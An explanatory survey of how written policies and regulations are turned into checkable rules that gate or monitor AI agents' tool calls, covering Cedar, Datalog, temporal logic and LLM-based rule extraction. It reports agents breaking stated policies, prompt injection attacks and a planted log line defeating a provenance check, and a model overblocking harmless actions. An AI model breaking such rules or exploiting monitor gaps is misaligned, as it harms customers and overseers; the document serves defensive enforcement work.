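# Turning Regulations, Incident Reports and Professional Codes into Machine-Checkable Constraints for AI Agents

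## Written rules, AI agents and checkable constraints

A machine-checkable constraint is a condition on an AI agent's actions that a program can evaluate as satisfied or violated. Such conditions usually begin as prose, such as a traffic code, a clinical guideline, a financial regulation, a company's refund policy, or the recommendations at the end of an accident report. People wrote these texts for readers with tacit knowledge, which is what competent practitioners know and use but the written rule leaves out. AI agents now do some of the same work under the same rules, and researchers and software companies have begun to translate the texts into a form that a program can check against each action an agent attempts. The first step is extraction, which means producing structured rules from a text, by hand or with a language model.

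An agent here is an AI system that acts through tools, software interfaces or a vehicle's controls, rather than only producing text. Many agents are built around a large language model. In the loop described in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), the model either writes to the user or calls a tool at each step, and the tool's output is added to the text the model reads before its next step. A tool call is a request to a piece of software, with named arguments, such as `issue_refund(order, amount)`. The model only emits the request, and an ordinary program carries it out, so another program can inspect the request before that happens.

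### Why a policy in the prompt does not bind the agent

The easiest way to give an agent a policy is to paste it into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. Models often follow these instructions, but the prompt cannot enforce them. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code describes a project's written instructions as "context, not enforced configuration". It warns that long instruction files reduce adherence and that the model may pick one instruction arbitrarily when two contradict each other. To block an action regardless of the model's output, Anthropic recommends a hook, a small program that runs before the tool call.

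Attackers can also plant commands in the text a language model reads. The model reads its instructions, the customer's messages and the contents of any web page it opens as one stream, so it may obey a planted command. This attack is called prompt injection, and it is one reason AWS, Amazon's cloud division, advises customers in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* to treat the model as an untrusted actor.

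The tools may offer no protection either. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied the airline desk in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. A cancellation tool there may check that a reservation exists and then cancel it, even when the airline's policy forbids cancellation because of the fare class or timing. The customer gets a confirmation, the database is wrong, and no error appears. With GPT-4o mini, a small model, 78% of the observed failures were silent in this way. In the benchmark's retail shop, the tools enforce their own preconditions, and extra checks added little.

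Hong and colleagues measured how often agents break rules stated in their prompts. On the airline tasks, 52% of GPT-4o's runs and 20% of GPT-5's contained at least one violation. GPT-5's rate was 78% on medical-record tasks where the agent had only generic tools and a simulated user tried to manipulate it. These figures are a poor guide to today's rates because they cover only requirements that a program can check, and both models have since had stronger successors. An outside check would still be useful if the rates fell. A better model makes forbidden refunds rarer, but a company that moves other people's money may want to prevent them altogether.

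### From a sentence to a gate

Hong and colleagues give "refunds above $50 require approval" as an example of a company rule. Before a program can apply it, somebody has to find the action that the sentence governs, here `issue_refund`, and break the rest into predicates, which are true-or-false tests. Two will do: `amount > 50`, and `approved(order, amount)`, which is true when an authorised person has approved this refund. The rule becomes:

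```
block issue_refund(order, amount)
   if amount > 50 and not approved(order, amount)
```

Each predicate then needs grounding, which means connecting it to data the system has when it decides. The refund amount is in the call. The approval must come from somewhere the model cannot write to, such as a table of approvals in the order system, because a gate that relied on the agent's claim of approval would let the agent approve its own refunds. In an AWS discount example, the customer's tier likewise comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, while the order quantity comes from the model's call and needs checking. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes actions that look proper given everything the agent can see but break policy because of an attribute or earlier event it cannot see. A gate helps in these cases only if it has access to the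 missing fact.

A gate is a program that checks each proposed action against the rules and allows or blocks it. Reddy and colleagues define theirs as a function

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

which calls no language model and changes no data. Given a refund of $40, the refund gate allows the call. Given $80 and no entry in the approvals table, it rejects the call and returns a reason, which the agent reads in place of the tool's result. The agent can then ask a manager, and once the approval is on record the same call goes through. *LedgerAgent* (2026) contains a worked case of this kind of recovery. A customer wants $989.70 back on a Mastercard. The card is a valid payment method in the customer's profile, so a general check passes, but the order's payment history shows a gift card. The gate sends the call back, and the agent redirects the refund to the gift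 card.

The sentence leaves several questions open, such as whether two $30 refunds on one order count as $60 and whether store credit counts as a refund. The programmer has to settle them, perhaps without noticing. Even plain wording can be coded incorrectly. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, which teaches customers to write such rules, states a refund limit of "$500 or less", but its code tests `amount < 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly $500. The mistake is small, but AWS has offered these gates as a finished commercial product since 3 March 2026, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Customers can write a policy in English and have software convert it.

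Engineers also have to decide what happens when the gate crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call proceed, so that faulty checks would not cause new refusals. A shop might well prefer to block the call when it involves a large refund.

### Obligations, prohibitions, permissions

The refund sentence states an obligation to get approval, and the gate enforces it as a prohibition on paying before the approval exists. This works because there is a call to block. An agent can break the rule "email the customer a reason within two days of refusing a refund" by doing nothing, and a gate that checks only proposed calls cannot detect that. To enforce this rule, the program needs a clock and a list of open duties. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) separates forbidden actions from omitted steps, such as a missing identity check, and points out that checks on single actions do not guide an agent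 through a longer procedure. Its system therefore stores the procedure as a graph and tracks where each request stands in it.

A permission states what the agent may do. Permissions add little in a system that allows everything no rule mentions. They matter more in Cedar, the policy language in the AWS product, which denies every call that no `permit` rule matches. It also lets a matching `forbid` rule override any `permit`.

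Conditions, such as "above $50", narrow the cases to which a rule applies. Exceptions remove some of those cases. Suppose the shop adds "except for recalled goods" to its approval rule. The rule then no longer applies to a $90 refund on a recalled kettle, but the refund is not necessarily permitted. Another rule may bar refunds after a year, or there may be no rule that allows this agent to issue refunds. AWS notes that in Cedar, an `unless` clause on a prohibition lifts the prohibition but does not grant permission. Extraction tools have to keep these parts of a rule distinct. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) tags candidate clauses as obligations, prohibitions, exceptions or definitions, among other types, and stores a rule's conditions and exceptions in separate fields.

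### Blocking, monitoring and testing

The same two predicates that block a refund can also be run on the shop's log afterwards, to find every refund above $50 made without approval. The money has gone by then, but a monitor can use facts that did not exist at the time of the call, and a false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes, whereas at a gate it would have turned away a customer. Hong and colleagues counted violations this way, with checks that recorded each breach and let the call run. *POLAR* (2026) separates the verdict on a call from the response to it, so the same verdict can veto the call, lead to a request for the user's confirmation, or only produce a log entry.

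Engineers can also derive a test from the rule before they deploy the agent. They set up an order with an $80 refund due, no approval on file and an impatient customer, and the agent fails if it calls `issue_refund`. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar test on 13 models small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The agent works through a queue of ten items, the seventh of which is a refund above the approval limit without a manager's approval, and a program detects the violation by reading the tool call. The task prompt does not state the rule, so a failure in that test does not show that the agent disobeyed a written policy. Both kinds of test show what an agent tends to do in the situations their designers thought of, but neither prevents violations after deployment.

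### Coverage, fidelity, violation rate and overblocking

Coverage is the share of a document's requirements that have a working constraint. If the shop's policy contains ten requirements and its engineers have working constraints for eight of them, coverage is 80%. Fidelity is how closely a formal rule matches the meaning of the clause it came from. It has no natural unit, but Datla and colleagues estimate something close to it by comparing extracted rules, field by field, with rules that human annotators wrote.

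Now let the agent propose 100 calls, of which the policy forbids 20.

| | Blocked | Executed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Permitted calls | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The violation rate is the share of executed actions that break the policy, here 6 of 82, or 7.3%. Overblocking is the refusal of actions that the policy permits, here 4 of 80, or 5%. Four of the six violations might break the two requirements that nobody encoded, which is a coverage gap. A fidelity error might explain the other two, if the rule accepts any employee's approval but the policy requires a manager's. The four wrongly blocked calls might all be refunds of exactly $50, blocked because a programmer wrote "at least" instead of "above".

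By the same counts, the gate missed 30% of the forbidden calls, and 14 of its 18 blocks were correct, a precision of 78%. Precision should be checked separately for each rule, because Reddy and colleagues found that one of their gates was right in all 161 of its interventions and another in only 5% of its own.

A published violation rate is hard to interpret without knowing which actions the researchers counted. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) counts tool calls that change a record. On the τ²-bench airline tasks, 234 of 353 such calls broke the policy without a gate (66.3%), compared with 3 of 116 with one (2.6%). The total fell by two thirds, but the number of compliant calls fell only from 119 to 113, so the gate does not seem to have achieved its low rate by blocking legitimate work. The rate without the gate depends on how one reads the clause about when the agent must ask the customer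 to confirm. A more permissive reading lowers it from 66.3% to 36.8%.

Evaluations need to count attempted violations separately from executed ones, because a gate can block violations without reducing how often the agent attempts them. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), attacks on an untrained base model succeeded in 12.4% of runs without a gate and in none with one. The agent attempted a violation in 37.2% of runs without the gate and 39.2% with it.

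### The British Nationality Act and rules as code

The idea of running a legal text as a program is decades older than AI agents. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated most of a 1981 statute into the logic behind the programming language Prolog, where each rule has the form "A if B and C". Fariba Sadri, then a student, did the translation in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. The complete act came to about 500 rules, of which some 150, on how a person acquires citizenship, ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The program worked backwards from a question such as whether Peter is a citizen, asked the user for missing facts, and could explain its answer. The group's simplest way to handle vague terms was to give a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Negation was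 harder. The act treats an abandoned newborn as a citizen "unless the contrary is shown", so a program that assumed the parents did not qualify whenever information about them was missing would deny citizenship to the foundlings the act was meant to protect. The group had chosen a statute that had no case law yet, and said that they were not simulating legal reasoning. They also suggested that an airline might turn its refund rules into a program in the same way.

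Governments have explored a related idea called "rules as code", a name coined by New Zealand's Better Rules team. *Cracking the Code*, an OECD working paper by Mohun and Roberts (2020), describes it as creating an official, machine-consumable version of some government rules alongside the ordinary text, ideally while officials are still drafting. At present, each business that needs a law in its software translates it separately, and the translations can differ. In 2020, public-sector teams in Australia, Canada, France, Germany and Jersey were experimenting with the approach, but Mohun and Roberts knew of no large-scale use, and nobody had settled the coded version's legal status or how to correct errors in it. *Rules as Code will let computers apply laws and regulations*, an article in The Conversation, points out that whoever codes a rule also codes one interpretation of it. An official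 version would still have this problem. The software platforms developed around the movement can apply formal rules at scale, but Datla and colleagues observe that experts must first turn the text into logic.

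## Formal languages for writing rules a machine can check

Anyone who turns a text into logic has to choose a notation, and the choice affects how much of the text the formal rule can hold. The refund rule used so far needs only an amount and an approval, which almost any notation can express. Suppose the shop rewrites it:

> A refund above $50 requires approval. The approval must come before the refund and lapses after 24 hours. Recalled goods are exempt.

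The new wording adds a sequence, a deadline and an exception. If a manager approves an $80 refund at 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent may pay it at 8 a.m. on Tuesday but not at 10 a.m. A $90 refund on a recalled kettle needs no approval.

### Triggers and predicates

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small rule language for agents. Each rule names a triggering event, some predicates and a response:

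```
rule @refund_approval
trigger
    issue_refund
check
    amount_above_50
    !is_recalled
    !approved_in_last_24h
enforce
    stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent is about to call `issue_refund`, AgentSpec evaluates the three predicates and ends the run if all are true. Instead of `stop`, the rule could use `user_inspection`, which asks the user to confirm, or `llm_self_examine`, which tells the model about the violation and lets it plan another action.

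All three additions appear in the rule, but only as names. Each predicate is a Python function that somebody has to write, and `approved_in_last_24h` both searches past approvals and compares times. Using Python functions as predicates makes the language flexible enough for coding agents, household robots and cars. In the robot tests, hand-written rules reduced the completion rate for hazardous instructions from as much as 79% in one hazard category to zero in all ten, while completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The predicates took less than three milliseconds to evaluate on average.

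### Cedar and its outside memory

Cedar, the language in Amazon's commercial gate, puts more of the rule on the page. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, define a request by its principal (who is acting), action, resource (what the action affects) and context (other data, such as the current time). *AutoCedar* (2026) gives the general form of a rule as an effect, a scope in brackets, and optional `when` and `unless` conditions. The refund rule becomes:

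```
forbid (principal,
        action == Action::"issue_refund",
        resource)
when {
  context.amount_cents > 5000 &&
  (!(context has seconds_since_approval) ||
   context.seconds_since_approval > 86400)
}
unless { resource.recalled };
```

Here `&&` means "and", `||` means "or", and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The `has` test covers orders that nobody has approved. Without it, the missing value would cause an error, and *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores any policy that raises an error when it makes a decision. If another policy permitted refunds in general, the unapproved refund would go through. Cedar's validator can catch this mistake in advance if the engineers have declared the value optional.

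The rule contains no way to determine when the manager approved the refund. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes Cedar as "stateless by design". Cedar decides each request from the policies and the data supplied with it, and keeps no record of earlier requests. Another program therefore has to store the approval, read a clock and calculate `seconds_since_approval`. Mondl and colleagues similarly use outside code to report whether the user of a medical-records agent has confirmed a pending change. *OpenKedge* (2026) has a Cedar rule that stops low-trust agents from updating a record within an hour of a human's edit, and the surrounding system again supplies the elapsed time.

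*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) specifies that such a memory should contain every action the gate has admitted, a trusted time, the permission and policy version now in force, and security labels for data the agent has received. The history carries over between interfaces, so an agent cannot clear its record by switching from a software interface to a web page.

### Datalog

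Datalog, a language that began in database research, can work directly on a stored history:

```
Deny(a) :- Refund(a, o, m), m > 50,
           not Recalled(o), not FreshApproval(o, m).

FreshApproval(o, m) :- Approved(o, m, t), Now(n),
                       n - t <= 86400.
```

`:-` means "if" and each comma means "and". `a` is the proposed action, `o` the order, `m` the amount, `t` the time of approval and `n` the current time. The program denies a refund above $50 if it can find neither a recall nor an approval from the past day. It doesn't need to check that the approval came before the refund, because the database holds only approvals already given.

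In Datalog, `not` means that the program cannot derive the statement from its facts. The program therefore treats a missing approval as no approval, which is what the shop wants. But it also treats a missing recall notice as no recall, so the owner of a faulty kettle may have to wait for a manager.

Datalog rules can also refer to themselves. For example, one rule can let managers approve refunds, and a second can let anyone with this power delegate it. Together they cover a chain of delegation of any length. Cedar can follow a hierarchy that the application supplies, but its policies cannot define a new relation in this way. Datalog's main restriction is on negation, because the engine must be able to finish computing `FreshApproval` before it evaluates `not FreshApproval`. With this restriction, every evaluation ends and gives a single answer.

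In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built a gate based on Datalog. The gate records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action and gives these links to the rules as facts. Average success on τ²-bench's airline tasks across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rose from 74.7% to 81.5% with the gate, and the median decision took less than a millisecond.

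### Metric temporal logic

In Datalog a deadline is a subtraction that the author has to set up. Metric temporal logic has symbols for it:

□ ∀o,m ( refund(o,m) ∧ m > 50 ∧ ¬recalled(o) → ◆[0,24h] approved(o,m) )

The square □ means "at every moment of the run", and ∀o,m means "for every order o and amount m". ∧, ¬ and → stand for "and", "not" and "if … then". The filled diamond ◆ means "at some moment up to now", and the interval beside it limits this to the past 24 hours. So whenever the agent refunds more than $50 on goods that are not under recall, somebody must have approved that refund within the past 24 hours.

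Because ◆ looks backwards, a gate can evaluate the formula before the refund happens. The duty to email a customer within two days of refusing a refund needs the open diamond ◇, which looks forwards:

□ ∀o ( refuse(o) → ◇[0,48h] email(o) )

A monitor cannot detect a breach of this rule until the 48 hours have passed. Rules about totals pose a different problem. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that basic past-time logic can express order and a limit on the number of steps, but cannot calculate a rate over a period. A cap of $500 in refunds per customer per day would need an extension that can add up amounts.

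Temporal formulas also depend on a complete and trustworthy record of events. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval" and ran an existing monitor, MonPoly, over published logs of agents under attack. The logs rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times. On GPT-4o's runs in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs, rising to 79.2% of harmless runs in the banking tasks. With no approvals in the log, every payment looked unapproved, and a list of forbidden keywords would have given the same verdicts. An attacker can also write to the record. One planted line defeated a simple check on where data came from in 94–99% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos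 and colleagues fixed this by tying each value to the lookup that produced it.

### Exceptions, answer sets and deontic logic

All the versions so far put the exception for recalled goods inside the main rule. Plain if-then logic requires this, because a new fact can never cancel a conclusion. If one rule requires approval for refunds above $50 and another states that refunds for recalled goods need no approval, the two rules contradict each other when applied to the recalled $90 kettle. Merging them avoids the contradiction, but a statute may have a dozen exceptions spread over several sections. The merged condition would no longer resemble the statute's text, and it would have to be edited after every amendment.

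Defeasible deontic logic keeps the rules separate and states which one wins:

r1: refund_above_50 ⇒ O approval

r2: recalled ⇒ P ¬approval

r2 > r1

The arrow ⇒ means "normally leads to", O means "it is obligatory that" and P means "it is permitted that". The last line gives r2 priority over r1. Both rules apply to the kettle, but r2 takes priority, so the agent may pay without approval. Only r1 applies to a $90 coat, so the agent must get approval. If the shop later learns that the coat has been recalled, that obligation disappears without anyone editing r1. Cedar has only one fixed priority, `forbid` over `permit`, so a separate `permit` for recalled goods could not override the general prohibition, and the exception had to go into the prohibition's `unless` clause.

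Deontic logic also separates what an agent must do from what it does. A rule writer can therefore add a duty that arises from a breach, such as telling a manager the same day about any refund paid without approval. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) reports that early work on driving rules used this logic for obligations that a driver may sometimes break with justification. Basic deontic logic does not represent time, so the 24-hour limit needs either a temporal extension or a ready-made predicate.

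Answer set programming looks like Datalog but can return several acceptable outcomes:

```
1 { refund(O) ; ask_manager(O) ; refuse(O) } 1 :- request(O).
:- refund(O), above_50(O), not recalled(O), not fresh_approval(O).
```

The first line makes the solver choose exactly one of three actions for each request. The second has nothing to the left of `:-`, so the conditions on the right must never all hold together. For an $80 refund with no approval and no recall, the solver returns two answer sets, one in which the agent asks a manager and one in which it refuses.

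The language also has two kinds of negation. `not recalled(O)` means that the program cannot derive that there was a recall, while `-recalled(O)` means that it can derive that there was none. A shop could use this difference to send unclear cases to a person. It would also have helped with the abandoned newborns in the British Nationality Act. Time is awkward to represent in this language too, because solvers usually replace variables with every possible value before they start. A program that treats each second of a day as a separate step can therefore become very large.

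LegalRuleML, which the standards body OASIS published in 2021, is an XML format for storing and exchanging legal rules. It has tags for obligations, permissions, prohibitions and the priority of one rule over another, and it can link each rule to its source clause, jurisdiction and the dates when it was in force. It can also record rival interpretations of the same clause. The format does not decide cases, so a gate would need software to translate the file into one of the executable languages.

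### Checking a rule while the agent runs

General temporal logic covers runs that never end, and an ordinary solver cannot decide such formulas directly. An agent's history is finite, however, so a program can replace "at some earlier moment" with a list of the events that have happened. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, use this to check the written instructions that accompany agent skills, which are packages of tools and guidance. Their language has six basic forms, including absence (this must never happen), response (this must follow) and precedence (this must come first). A precedence rule expands to:

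⋀e ( ψ(e) ⇒ ⋁e′≺e ψ′(e′) )

For every event e (⋀), if e matches the pattern ψ, at least one earlier (≺) event e′ (⋁) must match ψ′. In the shop, ψ matches a refund and ψ′ matches an approval of the same order. Suppose the history contains an approval of order 18 and a lookup of order 17, and the agent tries to refund order 17. Neither earlier event is an approval of order 17, so the refund violates the formula. VIGIL passes the recorded facts and the formula to the SMT solver Z3, which reports that they cannot all be true together and identifies the refund as the source of the conflict. VIGIL then blocks the call. It runs one such query for each rule. The language can require approval to come first, but it cannot make the approval lapse after 24 hours, because its only bounded form counts events rather than time.

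Claude Opus 4.6 translated the English instructions into these forms. On 152 recorded runs, VIGIL flagged 69 of the 72 that broke a rule and 8 of the 80 that did not, which gives 95.8% recall and 89.6% precision. AgentSpec found 34 of the 72, although its predicates can be programmed to search the history. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as an LLM judge of whole runs, found 48. VIGIL's advantage over the judge nearly disappeared on AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation. VIGIL's check took 0.27 seconds on average, and the translation took about four seconds. VIGIL cannot detect what happens inside a script. In one case it missed, a single Python program wrote an archive without the promised encryption and deleted the original file before anyone could check the result.

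Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, apply rules while the model is still producing a tool call. In their language, Agent-C, the refund rule reads:

```
before(
  issue_refund(order=o, amount=m),
  m > 50 && state(recalled(o)) == false,
  approve(order=p, amount=q),
  p == o && q == m
)
```

An approval that meets the condition on the last line must come before any refund that meets the condition on the second line. `state` reads a value from the shop's database. Agent-C's events have no timestamps, so the 24-hour limit would need another `state` check.

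Once the model has written the name and arguments of a tool call, Z3 tests whether the run could still satisfy every rule with that call added. If not, Agent-C discards the call, makes the rejected choice less likely, and has the model generate again from the tool's name. This requires access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers do not fully expose, so for their models Agent-C rejects the complete call and prompts again.

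On retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, Agent-C raised the share of Qwen3-32B's runs that followed the policy from 37.7% to 100%, and the share that also completed the task from 25.5% to 53.3%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these shares rose from 93.0% to 100% and from 76.5% to 80.5%. Across the retail and airline tasks, Qwen3-32B took 44% longer with Agent-C. The perfect scores cover only the rules that the researchers encoded. For example, they recorded customers' consent through an extra tool called `action_confirmed`, so an agent that called the tool without asking the customer would still satisfy the ordering rule.

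### The cost of a richer language

Very simple languages can't express enough rules. *Brain API* (2026) tested a format that can only compare a field with a fixed value, and the format covered less than a quarter of Cedar's published example policies. Most of the other policies compare one thing with another. The shop would need this kind of comparison to require that the approver and the seller be different people.

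Cutler and colleagues describe the opposite problem, that a more expressive language is harder to keep fast, safe and open to analysis. They limited Cedar so that a solver can compare two versions of a policy and produce a request that the versions decide differently. Encoding and solving such questions took 75 milliseconds on average. A manager who cannot read Cedar could still look at the request and say whether the shop should pay that refund. Palumbo and colleagues warn that such analyses are not always complete for Datalog policies with recursion.

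Extraction can go wrong in any of these languages. OpenAI's o1, asked to write an AgentSpec rule against harmful pouring, banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. A richer language gives the translator more to get wrong. Li and colleagues found that the model sometimes chose the wrong temporal form, and in one case it dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk calendar changes, so VIGIL flagged a single rescheduled meeting. Kamath and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the Agent-C rules for the retail policy. Qwen3-8B scored the same with those rules as with the hand-written ones. However, the test covered only one fairly short policy, and equal scores do not show that the two sets of rules mean the same thing.

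Formal rules can also be hard to review. Every version of the refund rule, including the temporal formula, allows the agent to pay the same $80 twice on one approval. The shop's English sentence leaves open whether that is acceptable, but a manager would probably notice the question sooner there than in a line of symbols. Cedar's version is easier to read partly because other code calculates values such as `seconds_since_approval`. If that code starts the clock when the agent requests approval instead of when the manager grants it, the value will be wrong, and reading the policy won't reveal the error.

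## Extracting rules from statutes and governance documents

The shop's refund policy is three sentences long, and an engineer who finds it unclear can ask the manager who wrote it. Statutes and governance frameworks are longer, often define a term in one place and use it in another, and change when a legislature, an agency or a court revises or reinterprets them. Datla and colleagues built a pipeline called Policy-to-Tests that uses language models to turn such documents into structured rules. They ran it on Articles 8–15 of the EU AI Act, which cover high-risk AI systems, and on the HIPAA Privacy Rule, the main US regulation on the privacy of medical records. They also ran it on parts of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST, and Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard. Processing the four documents cost about $20. Experienced annotators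 need five to eight minutes per rule, so the same rules would have taken them 32 to 51 hours.

### From paragraph to record

The pipeline first removes boilerplate and splits the document into passages. Each passage gets an identifier that stays with every rule drawn from it, so a reviewer can trace the rule back to its source. Datla and colleagues chose paragraphs as the passages because single sentences often left out a qualifier in the sentence before or after, and overlapping groups of sentences led the model to restate the same rule several times.

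An optional filter, written in ordinary code, then picks out the passages likely to contain an enforceable rule. It looks for words of obligation and exception, named actors, deadlines, thresholds and cross-references, and gives less weight to definitions. The filter reduces the number of model calls, but it can miss a duty that drafters spread over several bullet points or wrote without the usual words.

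A language model next fills in a fixed form for each rule. HIPAA's paragraph on marketing, § 164.508(a)(3), shows what this involves. As printed in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, it requires a "covered entity", such as a hospital or health insurer, to obtain the patient's authorization before using medical data for marketing. Face-to-face communications and promotional gifts of nominal value are exempt. A correct record would look roughly like this:

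```
source        HIPAA Privacy Rule, § 164.508(a)(3)(i)
actor         covered entity
data domain   protected health information
context       marketing
hazard        patient data used for marketing without consent
requirement   obtain an authorization for the use or disclosure
conditions    none
exceptions    face-to-face communication with the individual;
              promotional gift of nominal value
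evidence      authorization
severity      high
testable      yes (access check, log check)
```

Under the same paragraph, if a third party pays the covered entity for the marketing, the authorization must state this. This requirement needs its own record, with the payment as its condition.

Such a record is not yet executable. The actor, data domain and context come from fixed lists, but the hazard, requirement, conditions and exceptions are free English text. To build a gate from it, an engineer must still write a predicate that recognises marketing and connect another to the hospital's file of authorizations.

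### Checking the draft rules

A second model call checks each record for a missing hazard, an empty scope, evidence that nobody could verify, or a requirement that conflicts with its own exceptions. When it finds a fault, a repair model makes the smallest edit that fixes it. The pipeline can also reword the source clause slightly and extract the rule again, to check whether it changes from a duty to a prohibition.

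Another optional check encodes the rules as logical constraints and uses an SMT solver to find rules with overlapping scopes where one requires what another forbids. HIPAA requires hospitals to keep signed authorizations, so the solver could catch a faulty extraction that forbids keeping them. It would not detect the missing exception for small gifts, because the stricter rule is consistent with the others. It might also miss a real contradiction if one record has "authorization" and another has "written permission", unless an earlier step maps both terms to the same predicate.

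A formally valid rule can still be wrong. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) measures this for rules about who may read or change which data. A fixed grammar made all 714 of the model's outputs compile, but only about 44% matched the reference exactly. The compiler also checks for conflicts. It reports an error if a permission and a prohibition cover the same action under the same condition, and only a warning if the conditions differ.

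Policy-to-Tests then removes duplicate rules, first by comparing their fields and then by merging those with very similar meanings. Datla and colleagues give an example from Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, on using sensitive personal data to detect bias. One extracted rule requires providers to verify and document that other data would not suffice. Another requires them to keep records of why the sensitive data were necessary and why alternatives would not work. The pipeline merged the two, which seems debatable because a provider can record its reasons and still be wrong about the alternatives.

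### Which rules can be tested

Finally, a model decides whether each rule has an objective pass-or-fail test and where the evidence would come from.

| Document | Unique rules | Testable | Testable from inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33.3% | 0 |
| NIST framework | 117 | 43.6% | 7 |
| Microsoft standard | 140 | 75.0% | 7 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 77 | 85.7% | 31 |

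These rows add up to 385 rules, of which 239 (62%) are testable. The published figures are 427 rules and 58.8% testable, apparently because they include a fifth document with 42 rules that has no row.

HIPAA's high share is plausible because the regulation names documents, signatures and expiry dates that someone can look for. The EU AI Act had a lower share than NIST's voluntary guide even though the Act is binding law, so legal force does not make a text testable.

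"Testable" is also defined broadly, since the evidence may be a system's logs, its configuration, its code repository or a signed attestation. Only 45 of the 385 rules (12%) could be tested from the AI system's inputs and outputs, and none of those came from the EU AI Act. An auditor might check a rule about a provider's documentation once a year, but such a rule is no use in a gate that inspects an agent's next action.

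### The right passage and the right rule

To measure accuracy, Datla and colleagues had two people independently mark the passages that contain rules and fill in the same form. A senior reviewer settled disagreements.

| Document | Passages marked by humans | Share found | Span F1 | Slot similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 20 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| NIST framework | 33 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
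| Microsoft standard | 71 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 43 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.26 |

Span F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. It depends only on whether the extracted rules came from passages that the humans marked, so a record that cited the marketing paragraph but misstated its rule as "never contact patients" would count as a success. Slot similarity compares the contents field by field. Actor, data domain and context score 1 if the lists share at least one item, and a language model scores the other fields from 0 to 1.

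So the pipeline usually selected the right passages, but what it wrote from them had limited resemblance to the human version. According to the abstract, the rules "closely match strong human baselines" on both kinds of measure. Only the span scores give that claim some support.

A score of 0.26 doesn't translate to "74% wrong", partly because two correct descriptions of a hazard can use quite different words. Passages that the pipeline missed also appear to count as zero, and if so, the average for the passages it found would be between about 0.34 and 0.44. The human annotators agreed more on where the rules were than on what they contained. Their chance-corrected agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.83 on whether a passage held a rule, 0.64 on the hazard and 0.63 on the actors. Those statistics are on a different scale from slot similarity, so a fair test of the claim would use slot similarity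 to score one annotator's forms against the other's.

The EU figures are also hard to reconcile. If the pipeline found 55% of the marked passages, its F1 could be at most 0.71 even with no false positives, so either the 0.55 or the F1 of 0.79 is probably wrong.

A company using the pipeline still needs someone who knows the law to compare each rule with its clause. The pipeline saves much of the searching and typing but less of the interpretation.

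### Do the extra checks help?

Datla and colleagues tested some of the pipeline's parts by adding them one at a time. Almost all the shares of passages found correspond to whole numbers of passages out of 71, the number marked in Microsoft's standard, so this test probably covered only that document.

| Model and steps | Share found | Slot similarity | Similarity of requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
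| GPT-5 mini, extraction only | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| with judge and repair | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| with duplicate removal as well | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o mini, extraction only | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| with judge and repair | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| with duplicate removal as well | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

Judging and repair helped GPT-5 mini a little. The paper reports better coverage for both models, but its results show that GPT-4o mini found fewer passages after this step and that its requirements became less similar to the human ones. The requirement is the part of the record that a gate would enforce, so a weak repair model may do more harm than good. Removing duplicates erased all the slot similarity that GPT-5 mini had gained from judging.

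Changing the model made a bigger difference than any of the checks tested. Both models are small and have much stronger successors, so a current model would probably score higher. The experiment did not cover the solver, the evidence check or the rewording test, so there is no evidence yet that they improve the rules.

### Three HIPAA rules on an assistant

In the paper's appendix, Datla and colleagues enforced three HIPAA rules on an AI assistant with NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for checking a model's outputs. The rules restricted patient data to permitted uses, barred genetic data from insurance underwriting, and required disclosure of payments for marketing. They tested the assistant with 20 ordinary prompts, 20 obfuscated prompts, and 20 compositional prompts, which combined several elements into one request. An LLM judge decided whether each response broke a rule.

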